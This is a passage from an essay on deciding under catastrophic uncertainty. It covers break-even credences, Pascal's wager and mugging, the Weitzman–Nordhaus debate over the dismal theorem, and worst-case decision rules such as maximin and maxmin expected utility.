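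The prospective borrower raised another difficulty. He expected money to be useless to him after AI transformed the world, either because everyone would be dead or because everything would be abundant. His willingness to borrow would reflect his combined credence in both outcomes, and abundance is not a catastrophe. People can avoid these problems by betting on nearer events, such as whether an AI system will break into a bank this year, but observation can already test those parts of the forecast.

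## When do high stakes justify acting on a hypothesis you think false?

Someone who thinks a threat is probably unreal can still have good reason to guard against it. Whether she does depends on what the precaution costs and how much of the loss it would prevent. Let c be the cost, which she pays whether or not the threat is real, and let A be the loss that the precaution averts if it is real. If her credence in the threat is p, the precaution is worth taking when

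p × A > c, which is the same as p > c / A

Suppose a threat would do 100 units of damage if nobody prepared for it. The units measure how bad an outcome is, so a loss of 100 is fifty times as bad as a loss of 2. A precaution does 2 units of harm but would cut the damage to 20, so anyone who takes it loses 2 if the threat is unreal and 22 if it is real. The break-even probability, above which the precaution lowers the expected loss, is c / A, where c is the harm the precaution does and A is the damage it would avert. Here that is 2/80, or 2.5%.

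| | Threat unreal | Threat real | Expected value at a credence of 1% | At 2.5% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 | −1 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Take the precaution | −2 | −22 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −3 |

Taking the precaution means giving up 2 units to avert a loss of 80, so the break-even probability is 2 / 80, or 2.5%. A person with a credence of 1% should do nothing, since she would give up 2 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.8. A person with a credence of 5% should act, even though she also disbelieves in the threat and puts the odds at nineteen to one against it. The householder's lower figure came from the same division, since paying $200 to avert a loss of $30,000 makes sense at any credence above about 0.7%.

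A includes only the damage that the precaution would prevent, though people who argue for a precaution often compare its cost with all the damage the threat would do. If this precaution had only a half chance of working, it would avert 40 units on average and the break-even probability would double to 5%. The cost should also include whatever else the resources could have achieved. If spending the same 2 units on a different danger would save an expected 8 units, they should go to this threat first only if our credence in it is above 10%, assuming the precaution is certain to work.

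A cautious person may reasonably act at a lower credence. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak argues that climate policy should put more weight on the worse possible consequences but still some weight on the better ones. One simple rule of this kind squares the probability of the better outcome, which makes the worse one count for more. This lowers the break-even probability in the example from 2.5% to about 1.3%, so a credence of 1% still isn't enough to justify acting.

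Higher stakes have a much larger effect. If the threat were a thousand times as bad and the precaution still prevented four-fifths of the damage for 2 units, the break-even probability would be one in 40,000, and the person with a credence of 1% should certainly act. The break-even probability keeps falling as the loss grows, and if the loss were infinite, any credence above zero would be enough to justify acting.

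### Pascal's wager and warnings from models

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, reasoned this way about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2001) describes the wager as an argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps to believe. Those who wager for God gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose something finite if God does not. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so wagering for God has the higher expected value however unlikely a person thinks God's existence is. Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will, so he advised doubters to act like believers, for example by going to mass, and let belief follow.

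Because the reward in Pascal's wager is infinite, expected value cannot rank options that each give a doubter some chance of winning it. Suppose he tosses a coin and wagers only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinite, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does staying in bed, if there is a one-in-a-million chance that he will get up later and wager.

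The philosopher Stephen Haller applied Pascal's reasoning to the environment. His paper *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* considers computer models of global systems that predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue. Nobody can validate these models with repeated trials on the planet, and in his book *Apocalypse Soon?* (2002) Haller holds that they can show which futures are possible but not which are probable. According to Harder's (2002) review of the book, Haller's examples suggest that people often misinterpret the models and extrapolate them beyond their usefulness. Haller still recommends precaution, addressing people unmoved by ethical arguments without asking them to be convinced by the models.

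Haller also draws on William James, who argued in 1896 that people must make some choices that the evidence cannot settle, because putting off the decision has the same effect as deciding one way. Whether to cut emissions is such a choice, since a country keeps emitting while its government waits for a validated model.

Haller is right that nobody needs to believe a model to take precautions against a catastrophe it predicts. But the mere possibility of catastrophe isn't enough to justify a precaution. In the example, the threat has a probability of 1%, and the precaution is still a waste. Haller therefore needs either a rough probability or a loss so great that almost any probability would justify the precaution, and a loss of that size brings back the difficulties of Pascal's infinite reward.

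### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) tried to show that ordinary economics implies a nearly unlimited loss. His argument concerns the tails of probability distributions, where the extreme outcomes lie. In a thin tail, such as the normal distribution's, the probability of an outcome falls at least exponentially as the outcome becomes more extreme. In a fat tail, it falls more slowly.

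Suppose economists assume that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If they knew how wide the curve was, disasters far out in the tail would be too improbable to matter much. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths the data allow gives Student's t-distribution, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. With ten degrees of freedom, or roughly ten observations, an outcome more than five units below the centre is about 900 times as probable as under the standard bell curve. An outcome more than ten units below is about 10^17 times as probable.

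The argument also depends on how much people value consumption when they have very little. Economists often assume that an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to someone whose consumption is C, where η measures aversion to risk and is typically 2. Someone living on a hundredth of today's consumption would then value an extra loaf of bread 10,000 times as much as we do. This value grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, while the probability in a fat tail shrinks only as a power, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite.

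Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that people should give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures. Collecting more data would not help, since any finite number of observations leaves the tail fat. The theorem therefore applies most strongly to hypotheses far outside past experience, where nobody can learn how rare the extremes are.

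To show that climate change might be such a case, Weitzman averaged 22 published studies and got roughly a 5% chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C, and about a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for methane and carbon dioxide released by thawing soils, he estimated about a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain", and they now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the very likely range of warming from a doubling at 2 to 5°C, although that range excludes some of the slow feedbacks Weitzman wanted to include. Better estimates of the middle of the range also do not refute the theorem, which depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as warming becomes more extreme.

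### What a finite loss changes

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, answered in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explains two of them. The tail must be fat enough, and the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He illustrates the second with an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, we should spend the money even if the probability of a collision were 10^−20, or 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus rejects this conclusion. People accept small risks of death in exchange for money, and he argues that societies likewise tolerate a tiny risk of extinction when removing it would be ruinously expensive.

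Weitzman had already put a limit on the loss. He used a number, λ, for the rate at which a society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. Studies of what individuals will pay for safety suggest that a person's own life is worth very roughly 100 times a year's consumption. Weitzman thought the figure for civilisation must be much higher, and tried 1,000. If η is 2, the share w of consumption that is worth giving up to remove a probability p of catastrophe follows from his model:

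1 / (1 − w) = 1 + p × λ

| λ | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk | Break-even probability for a complete remedy costing 2% of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1 in 49,000 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1 in 490,000 |

When the possible loss is finite, every precaution therefore has a break-even probability above zero, unlike in Pascal's argument, where the stakes are infinite. Even with the highest value of λ in the table, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true does not justify spending 2% of consumption.

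But the floor differs by a factor of a hundred between the top and bottom rows, and nobody knows which row is right. Weitzman's main reply in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) was that the real trouble is how strongly the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check. He called infinity "a side show". An economist can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or capping the harm, but the choice of cut-off or cap largely determines the policy.

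Nordhaus doubted that the tail was fat enough in any case. He pointed out that averaging the 95th percentiles of several independent studies exaggerates the uncertainty, because studies with little data count as much as studies with a lot. He also used ice cores to estimate an upper limit on warming. Over 400,000 years, temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation overstates how much warming the gas causes. That gave him an upper limit of around 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Such a limit rules out an infinite loss from rising temperatures, but the loss could still be enormous. Weitzman cites a study of warming of 11 to 12°C which found that more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat would sometimes kill people within about six hours.

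Nordhaus used economic history to estimate how likely extreme losses are. If the chance of consumption falling below a small fraction x of its normal level is proportional to x^k, a low k means a fat tail, and expected utility is finite as long as risk aversion, η, is less than k + 1. Using output data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated k at about 4.2 for declines of at least 15% and about 2.4 for collapses of more than 70%. Taking k as 3, he concluded that the theorem applies only if people's risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than they normally show.

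This evidence is weaker than it looks. Weitzman's theorem concerns the value of an extra unit of consumption, which has a finite average only if η is less than k itself, and the estimate of 2.4 for k is only slightly above the usual figure of 2 for η. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst collapses. The affected countries had neighbours that could still trade with them or send aid, so these data can hardly show how bad a global disaster would be.

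Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would be irrelevant to how much we should spend on defending against asteroids, even if they could cause unlimited harm. The break-even formula gives the same result, because A is the loss averted. An argument for acting on a catastrophe hypothesis therefore has to show what the proposed measure would do about the catastrophe, as well as how bad the catastrophe would be.

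Neither economist refutes the other. Nordhaus showed that the theorem doesn't require unlimited spending, though he still thought extreme events needed careful attention. Weitzman showed that a confident recommendation to do little often depends on a decision to leave out the worst cases. He compared the policymaker to a householder with two equally credible advisers, one who calls fire insurance unnecessary and one who recommends full cover. She shouldn't toss a coin, because an uninsured fire would cost her far more than a wasted premium. This reasoning is sound when each adviser has an even chance of being right. But if the fire were large enough, the same reasoning would support following an adviser with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and anyone can find such an adviser for any disaster.

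### When the precaution might be the catastrophe

The oldest reply to Pascal is that his God is not the only possible one. Another god might reward only the followers of a different religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who don't. If each of these gods has some positive probability, every choice carries some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite punishment. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan argues that the most ambitious version of this objection fails, but he defends a more modest one.

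Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, discuss the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. The philosopher Neil Manson raised a parallel objection to this principle in 2002, arguing that the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. No one can prove, for example, that a rapid ban on fossil fuels wouldn't cause a depression that ended in nuclear war, so the principle would forbid the ban as firmly as the emissions. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, similarly calls strong versions of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" because they rule out both regulation and inaction.

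Manson's objection defeats a rule based on mere possibility. It does less damage to someone who uses probabilities. Suppose that the precaution in the example has a probability q of causing a disaster that costs 80 units, as much as it would avert if the threat were real. It is then worth taking when

80p − 80q > 2, or p − q > 2.5%

With p at 5% and q at 1%, the difference is 4% and she should still act. With q at 3%, she should not.

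The cost of the precaution matters less as the stakes rise. If both disasters were a million times worse, p would have to exceed q by only one part in 40 million, and the decision would depend almost entirely on which was larger. Someone considering an enormous catastrophe therefore has to compare two small probabilities, and may have little idea which is larger. Weitzman accepted that economists should also weigh the tail risks of the solutions, such as the chance that carbon dioxide buried underground escapes.

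If there is no reason to think p is larger than q, the two cancel, as they do for the dropped pencil, and the cost of acting is reason enough not to act. For many real dangers, the reasons are stronger on one side. Physicists can explain in detail how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but a carbon tax would lead to nuclear war only through a series of political accidents that a warmer climate might just as easily cause.

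### The mugger and the fanatic

A frightening story can also include a demand, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 as "Pascal's mugging". The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger asks Pascal to estimate the chance that the mugger will keep his word, then raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

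The mugger promises only finite rewards, so excluding infinite rewards does not defeat his argument. He can make his promise a trillion times larger by adding a few words. To justify keeping his wallet, Pascal would need his credence in the promise to fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

The probability that the mugger is telling the truth may well fall as fast as his offer grows. A mugger who raises his offer whenever his victim hesitates is giving evidence that he will say anything. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more general reason. If a story involves N people, very few of them can decide what happens to all the rest, so a person should begin with a credence of no more than about 1 in N that she is one of those few. This would exactly cancel the effect of the mugger multiplying the number of people at stake. But it would also require astronomers who had tracked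 an incoming asteroid to distrust their telescopes if enough future lives depended on deflecting it.

Letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh everything else is called fanaticism. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended it in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), though most people treat it as an obvious mistake. On the view he defends, for any modest benefit that is certain and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize is large enough that that chance of winning it is better than the certain benefit.

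Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, explain why this is hard to deny. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, so she accepts. He then offers a hundred years at 0.999 times the previous probability, and so on. If she accepts each trade for the same reason, after 50,000 trades she has given up a certain year for a chance of about 2 in 10^22 of living another 10^50,000 years, and she will almost certainly die without getting any extra time.

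Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of such choices has an unattractive implication. On a reckless theory, every trade is worth making. On a timid theory, at some point even a vastly larger prize is not worth a tiny extra risk. The remaining option is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means denying that "better than" is transitive.

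Weitzman's cap on the loss is timid in this sense. Once a disaster is close to the worst that the scale allows, making it a thousand times larger hardly changes the expected value, so the mugger gains little by threatening a larger one. Timidity seems the most attractive of the three, but Wilkinson found an awkward consequence. If the total value of the world has a limit, the importance of saving more lives depends on how close the total already is to it. A decision about asteroids might then depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how happy they were, which seems absurd.

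Other philosophers recommend ignoring very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the next day and pays no attention to it. A threshold like this defeats the mugger's argument, but it makes decisions depend on how people describe a danger. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000, made up of twenty different causes with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each. Under Buffon's threshold, people have to take the disaster seriously if they consider it as a whole, but can ignore it if they consider its causes one by one. Weitzman objected to such cut-offs in climate economics because they treat a small, imprecise probability as exactly zero.

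None of these philosophers has found a theory without serious drawbacks, but the dispute matters only for very small probabilities. Someone with a credence of 3% who takes the precaution in the example is no more a fanatic than someone who buys fire insurance, and calling her a fanatic does not answer her argument. The charge is stronger against someone who multiplies a credence of one in a trillion by the number of people who might ever live.

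### Which stories deserve an entry in the calculation?

The obvious way to dismiss most frightening stories before doing any arithmetic is to ask whether anyone can describe a mechanism by which the disaster would happen. Weitzman applies this test when he compares climate change with genetically modified crops. Countless combinations of genes have arisen naturally over millions of years, and very few survived, which is a general reason to doubt that an engineered crop would overrun wild plants. He knew of no similar reason to expect the climate to absorb a sudden, very large injection of greenhouse gases.

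A known mechanism gives grounds for thinking that p is larger than q, which answers the many-gods objection. It is a much weaker test of whether p is large enough. People can always invent a mechanism, and each detail they add makes the story more convincing but less probable. Some real dangers would also fail the test, because nobody knows the mechanism before a surprise like Castle Bravo. It seems better to treat a known mechanism as evidence about a hypothesis's probability than to require one before considering the hypothesis.

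Another proposal is to demand less evidence when more is at stake. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, consider an experimental nuclear reactor that might melt down and kill either ten people or ten billion. It would be absurd to require equally strong evidence in both cases before taking precautions. But if the standard of evidence varies with the stakes, they argue, it will depend on whose ratings of the damage count, because the people who want to build the reactor and the environmentalists who oppose it will rate the damage differently. They think averaging the ratings would not help, because both sides have entrenched interests and the average will often stay the same whatever the real damage. The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replied that every rule for public decisions requires some way of settling conflicts of interest, and that ordinary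 politics provides one.

Steglich-Petersen's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The break-even probability is already a standard that falls as the stakes rise. If the same precaution would save ten billion lives instead of ten, the required credence is a billion times lower. People who disagree about the value of what a disaster would destroy will disagree about the threshold, as they would under any method that counts losses. Political interests are also unlikely to make the average rating the same for ten deaths as for ten billion.

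Carter and Peterson raise a further puzzle about ignoring negligible risks. Suppose an expert puts the probability that a chemical causes cancer at one in a billion, and we are only partly confident in the expert. If we multiply the probability by our confidence, the risk comes out even lower, so doubting the expert makes the chemical look safer. They agree that calculating the probability of safety instead would avoid this, but they ask what justifies that choice.

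The formula that Ord and colleagues used for colliders shows why high stakes can justify acting on a hypothesis you think false. It adds the risk if an expert's assessment is right to the risk if it is wrong, with each weighted by its probability. For example, if an expert considers the risk from a chemical negligible, we might be 90% confident in that assessment but put the risk at 1 in 10,000 if it is wrong. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000. Counting only the case where the expert is right would treat the chemical as certainly safe whenever the expert is wrong.

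If the evidence required falls as the stakes rise, the mugger can always meet the requirement by claiming higher stakes. A fixed minimum standard of evidence would stop him, but Turner and Hartzell point out that setting it too high would make precautionary rules useless when the science is unsettled, which is when they are meant to apply. Any minimum low enough to allow early warnings will also admit some bad hypotheses, and acting on those would use money needed for other dangers.

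### How long should anyone keep investigating?

Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that even trying to find out whether a threat is real can use up all available resources, making the risk a "black hole". If a danger might destroy humanity, making sure about it always seems more important than other things, so no amount of research is ever enough. Munthe doubts that people who urge action on existential risks can avoid this by calling for modest spending, because their main argument is the size of the harm, which gives no reason to spend modestly. He also rejects the reply that existential risks, unlike religious threats, are probable enough to deserve attention, since he regards any cut-off as arbitrary.

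The worked example suggests that the pull is weaker than Munthe fears. Suppose a perfect test could reveal whether the threat was real before anyone had to act. Without the test, a person with a credence of 1% would do nothing and expect to lose 1 unit. With it, she would take the precaution only if the threat was real and would expect to lose 0.22 units, so the test is worth 0.78 units to her. The test is worth most, 1.95 units, to someone exactly at the break-even probability. However terrible the threat, the test is never worth more than the 2 units that the precaution costs, because anyone could take the precaution without testing first.

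This limit applies only to research into whether the threat is real, not to research into better precautions. The measure in the example leaves 20 units of damage, and if those units stood for a remaining chance of human extinction, finding a way to remove them could be worth a great deal. The black hole is strongest for research into precautions. Further tests of an untestable hypothesis are worth nothing, so the money should go to checking the arguments or improving the precautions.

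Munthe first proposes looking for an option that is "good enough". He imagines ten ways of handling a new farming technology, from using it at once to never using it, with increasing amounts of study in between. If the middle option is good enough, less caution would be irresponsible and more caution would be much harder to justify. He rejects defining "good enough" by comparison with the other available options, because one overwhelming danger would then push the standard towards spending everything to avoid it. He also notes that if everyone already lived to 300, almost no risk would be worth taking to reach 400, whereas people who could only choose between living to 30, 40 or 50 might have no good enough option. The standard therefore has to be absolute, and Munthe admits that nobody has yet worked out what it should be.

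Munthe puts slightly more trust in the practical answer of deciding in advance when the effort will end. He thinks that people are reluctant to start a vast and vague project and that, once started, they keep finding reasons to continue. Preset end-points would help with both problems, and they can be somewhat arbitrary as long as they work reasonably well. He offers no experiments to support these claims about human nature and relies on readers to recognise them from what they see around them. If the threat is untestable, a rule to stop when the evidence shows we are safe would never take effect, so the end-point has to be a date or a sum of money.

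## Do worst-case rules require believing the worst?

A person who stops investigating on a preset date may still be unable to say whether the threat has a probability of 1% or 5%. If her precaution has a break-even probability of 2.5%, it is worth taking at 5% but not at 1%. She faces deep uncertainty, meaning that no single set of probabilities is well supported. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, and the best-known ones are based on how badly each act could turn out. A person who follows such a rule often behaves as a pessimist would.

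### Three rules

Write u(a, s) for the value of act a if the world is in state s. Under maximin, she finds the worst outcome of each act and chooses the act whose worst outcome is best:

choose a to maximise: min over s of u(a, s)

A maximin chooser doesn't need probabilities, or even a scale of value, so long as she can rank the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows how cautious maximin can be. She would choose an act that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, even if the chance of getting only 5 were one in a hundred.

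Under minimax regret, she compares each outcome with the best she could have had in the same state, and keeps the largest shortfall as small as possible:

choose a to minimise: max over s of [max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)]

Maximin and minimax regret can differ on which action counts as precautionary. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that people could treat with iron acetate. Treatment would harm the animals that drink from the lake (−5), but losing the lake would be worse (−12). One expert thinks the treatment will save the lake, one thinks the lake will recover anyway, and one thinks it will die whatever anyone does. The worst outcome of treating the lake is a dead lake and sick animals (−17), while the worst outcome of leaving it alone is a dead lake (−12), so under maximin people should leave it alone. But the maximum regret is 7 for leaving it alone and only 5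 for treating it, so under minimax regret they should treat it. Hansson sided with maximin.

Maxmin expected utility lets her use whatever she does know about the probabilities. She admits a set C of probability distributions, works out each act's expected value under every one of them, and judges the act by the lowest:

choose a to maximise: min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

Suppose her best guess at the probability of the threat is 1%, but she can't defend it against anyone who says 0.1% or 10%, so she allows for every probability in that range.

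| | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Expected value at 1% | Lowest expected value, 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | 78 | −1 | −10 |
| Take the precaution | −22 | 2 | −2.2 | −4 |

All three rules favour the precaution, although she would do nothing if she relied on her best guess. The rules can disagree if she narrows her range of probabilities. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) consider a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. They show that, to minimise the largest regret over a range of probabilities, the doctor should compare the midpoint of the range with the break-even probability. If our chooser's range ran from 0.1% to 4%, its midpoint of 2.05% would be below the break-even probability, and she would do nothing. Under maxmin expected utility she would still take the precaution,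 because at 4% the expected loss is 4 units if she does nothing and 2.8 if she takes it.

Maximin can also require more drastic precautions than maxmin expected utility. Under maximin, the householder with $40,000 of uninsured possessions would empty her house even at a credence of one in a million, as would the woman who treats the fire as settled. Under maxmin expected utility, if the householder allows for probabilities of fire up to 10%, her worst expected losses are $4,000 for leaving everything, $1,200 for moving the valuables and $3,000 for emptying the house. She therefore moves the valuables, as a hedger would.

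### Why the least favourable probability is not a belief

The chooser evaluates both acts in the table at 10%, but her bets would show that she doesn't believe the threat has that probability. Suppose the threat would leave people alive to collect, and someone offers her a $5 ticket that pays $100 if the threat is real. She refuses it because the least favourable probability is now 0.1%, which makes the ticket worth ten cents. She also refuses a $95 ticket that pays $100 if the threat is unreal, because at 10% it is worth only $90. Anyone with a credence above 5% would want the first ticket, and anyone with a lower credence would want the second. The probability she uses depends on which act she is assessing, whereas a belief about the threat would not change with the ticket on offer.

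The economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices of this kind in 1961. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 others, which are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $10 for drawing a black ball at random than for drawing a red one. They would also rather win $10 for drawing red or yellow than for drawing black or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring black to red requires black to be more probable, but preferring red or yellow to black or yellow requires red to be more probable, since yellow wins either way.

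A maxmin chooser who admits every possible mixture of red and yellow balls makes exactly these choices. To her, a bet on black is worth $3.33 and a bet on red is worth nothing, because there might be no red balls. A bet on red or yellow is worth $6.67, but a bet on black or yellow is worth only $3.33, because there might be no yellow balls. She uses each possibility to value one bet, but she cannot believe both, since 60 of the urn's balls are red or yellow.

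The formula for maxmin expected utility comes from a 1989 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who started from conditions on a person's preferences and derived the set of probabilities from them. Four of the conditions are close to ordinary expected utility theory. She can rank all acts consistently, small changes in the odds don't produce jumps in her ranking, she never prefers an act that does worse in every state, and she isn't indifferent between everything. The other two are distinctive:

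- Certainty-independence. If she prefers f to g, she still prefers f when someone mixes both, in the same proportions, with an act whose result doesn't depend on the state. Standard theory requires this for mixtures with any act.
- Uncertainty aversion. If she is indifferent between f and g, she likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either.

The urn shows why someone might accept uncertainty aversion. A $10 bet on red and a $10 bet on yellow are each worth nothing to the maxmin chooser. Half of each pays $5 if the ball is red or yellow, which is worth $3.33 however those two colours divide. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies all six conditions if and only if her choices fit the maxmin formula for some set of probabilities, and that her choices determine this set uniquely. The theorem describes her preferences but leaves open the thinking behind them. In *Two out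 of three ain't bad*, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi (2009) calls such formulas "merely convenient mathematical stand-ins for the underlying preferences".

Other economists start from a model they trust. Robust control, which came from engineering, is a way of designing a controller that still works if the engineer's model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied it to monetary policy in 2001. As Dominitz and Manski describe their approach, a central bank begins with one approximate model of the economy, admits every alternative within a limited distance of it, and picks the policy with the best worst case. In a closely related version the bank excludes no alternative but charges for distance:

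value of a = min over P of [E_P[u(a)] + θ × D(P, Q)]

Q is the trusted model, D measures how far P departs from it (usually by relative entropy), and θ sets how heavily departures are penalized. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the penalty in the general form of this rule as measuring the decision-maker's "reluctance to entertain" each probability.

Suppose Q assigns the threat a probability of 1% and θ is 50. Doing nothing then scores −3.1, with the minimum at a probability of about 7%. The precaution scores −2.2, with the minimum at about 1.5%. She therefore takes the precaution. Her calculation uses two different probabilities for the same threat, but she still trusts the model that puts it at 1%. If θ is 100, doing nothing scores −1.7 and she does nothing. The model does not determine which value of θ she should use.

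### How belief comes back in

A sceptic will ask where the range came from. If the chooser had admitted probabilities only up to 2%, the worst expected values would have been −2 for doing nothing and −2.4 for the precaution, so she would have done nothing. In this example a maxmin chooser acts exactly like someone whose credence is at the top of the range, so her reason for admitting 10% matters. She presumably thought 10% was reasonable and 50% was not, which is a judgement about how probable the threat might be. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) describes how an experimenter can recover the range by letting people split a stake between an event and its opposite at different odds. A maxmin chooser splits her stake when the odds fall inside her range, which the paper calls her "belief interval", and backs one side when they don't.

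She could avoid the judgement by admitting every probability from 0 to 1, but the rule would then become maximin. She would have to take precautions against any disaster anyone could describe, including one caused by dropping a pencil.

Dominitz and Manski take up a similar problem, which is that decision theory normally starts from a list of possible states without explaining how to draw it up. They had once advised people to include the "credible" states, but Manski found that the dictionary defined "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". They now propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying the regret in that state by it. The degrees need not add up to one, and Dominitz and Manski insist that they are not probabilities. They found that weighting works badly with maximin, because giving a state more weight can lead someone to abandon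 the act that suits it.

In this example, however, membership is hard to distinguish from probability. Let the state without a threat have membership 1 and the threat have membership μ. The largest weighted regret is 78μ for doing nothing and 2 for the precaution, so she should take the precaution if μ is above 2/78. Odds of 2/78 correspond to a probability of 2.5%. She would make the same choice if she treated μ as her odds on the threat and maximised expected value.

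The sceptic is right that worst-case rules still require a belief, but it is a weaker one than believing the worst. The chooser only has to think that her evidence can't rule out a 2.5% probability for the threat, even if her own best guess is 1%. Many scientists would say this about a danger they personally discount.

For an untestable hypothesis, though, the weaker judgement may last for ever. If each quiet year were 90% as likely with the threat as without it, the top of her range would fall from 10% to below 2.5% in fourteen years, and she could stop paying. But if the hypothesis is untestable, quiet years are not evidence, and only a better argument can lower the top of her range. She will keep paying until someone finds one, even if nearly everyone's best guess is far below the break-even probability.

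### Is it a mistake to fear unknown odds?

Some economists think the choices Ellsberg described are errors. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that they look reasonable only when no information arrives between the choice and the result. Suppose the maxmin chooser will win $10 if the ball is yellow, and must also bet on black or red in case it isn't. If she has to choose before hearing anything, she bets on red, because winning on either red or yellow is worth $6.67 to her. Now suppose someone will first tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the chance of black is at least a third, while the chance of red might be zero, so she will switch to black. At the start, that plan is worth only $3.33 to her, so if she foresees the switch, she will pay to avoid being told.

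Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the sets of probabilities in the theories behind worst-case rules have little to do with belief as economists understand it, because beliefs should change only in response to facts. In one approach that keeps the chooser to her original plan, the probabilities she discards after a given piece of news depend on sunk costs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein count this against the theories. But a person who wants to act on a catastrophe hypothesis without believing it could accept the point, since she never offered her set of probabilities as a belief.

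Siniscalchi replies that the chooser isn't averse to information. Hearing about the yellow ball informs her, but it also leaves her unable to carry out the plan she prefers. If she could bind herself in advance to bet on red, the information could not hurt her, and in other cases it would help. She gives up information to commit herself to a plan, much as a smoker throws away her cigarettes to commit herself to quitting. He adds that if she has thought her preferences over and still holds them, she violates no general principle of rationality, and that his critics are the ones who should be embarrassed.

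Siniscalchi's diagnosis seems correct, but the behaviour is still unattractive in a public body. A ministry that declined to hear new evidence about a danger because the evidence would upset its plan would rightly lose the public's trust. The problem is smaller for an untestable hypothesis, because little new evidence about it arrives, but it could still arise from new information about the costs of a precaution.

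Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why people choose as Ellsberg described. Outside laboratories, the person who offers a bet often knows more about it than the person who accepts, so someone buying a used car or backing a horse does well to assume that the unknown odds favour the other side. They think people carry this habit over to urns that nobody has rigged. The experiments don't settle whether this explanation is right. They also give limited guidance about catastrophes, because they have mostly confirmed Ellsberg's prediction for gains. Some studies find that when people stand to lose money, most prefer the unknown odds.

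If the explanation is right, worst-case rules suit some of the catastrophes on the list better than others. A terrorist looks for the weakest point in a city's defences, so planners should worry about the worst case there even if a randomly chosen attack would fail. Strangelets and the climate have no intentions, so this reason doesn't apply to them. A person may still want to guard against them more heavily than their expected losses require because she dislikes terrible outcomes, even when she knows the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) holds that this attitude, risk-avoidance, supports the precautionary principle better than an aversion to unknown probabilities does.

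### The bad prognosis and the conditions for heeding it

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave worst-case reasoning its best-known moral form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that the bad prognosis should take priority over the good one in decisions about technologies that could endanger humanity's future, an approach he called a "heuristic of fear". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a possible source of the idea of giving more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. Critics answer that anyone who does this consistently will form a distorted picture of the world and may do more harm than good.

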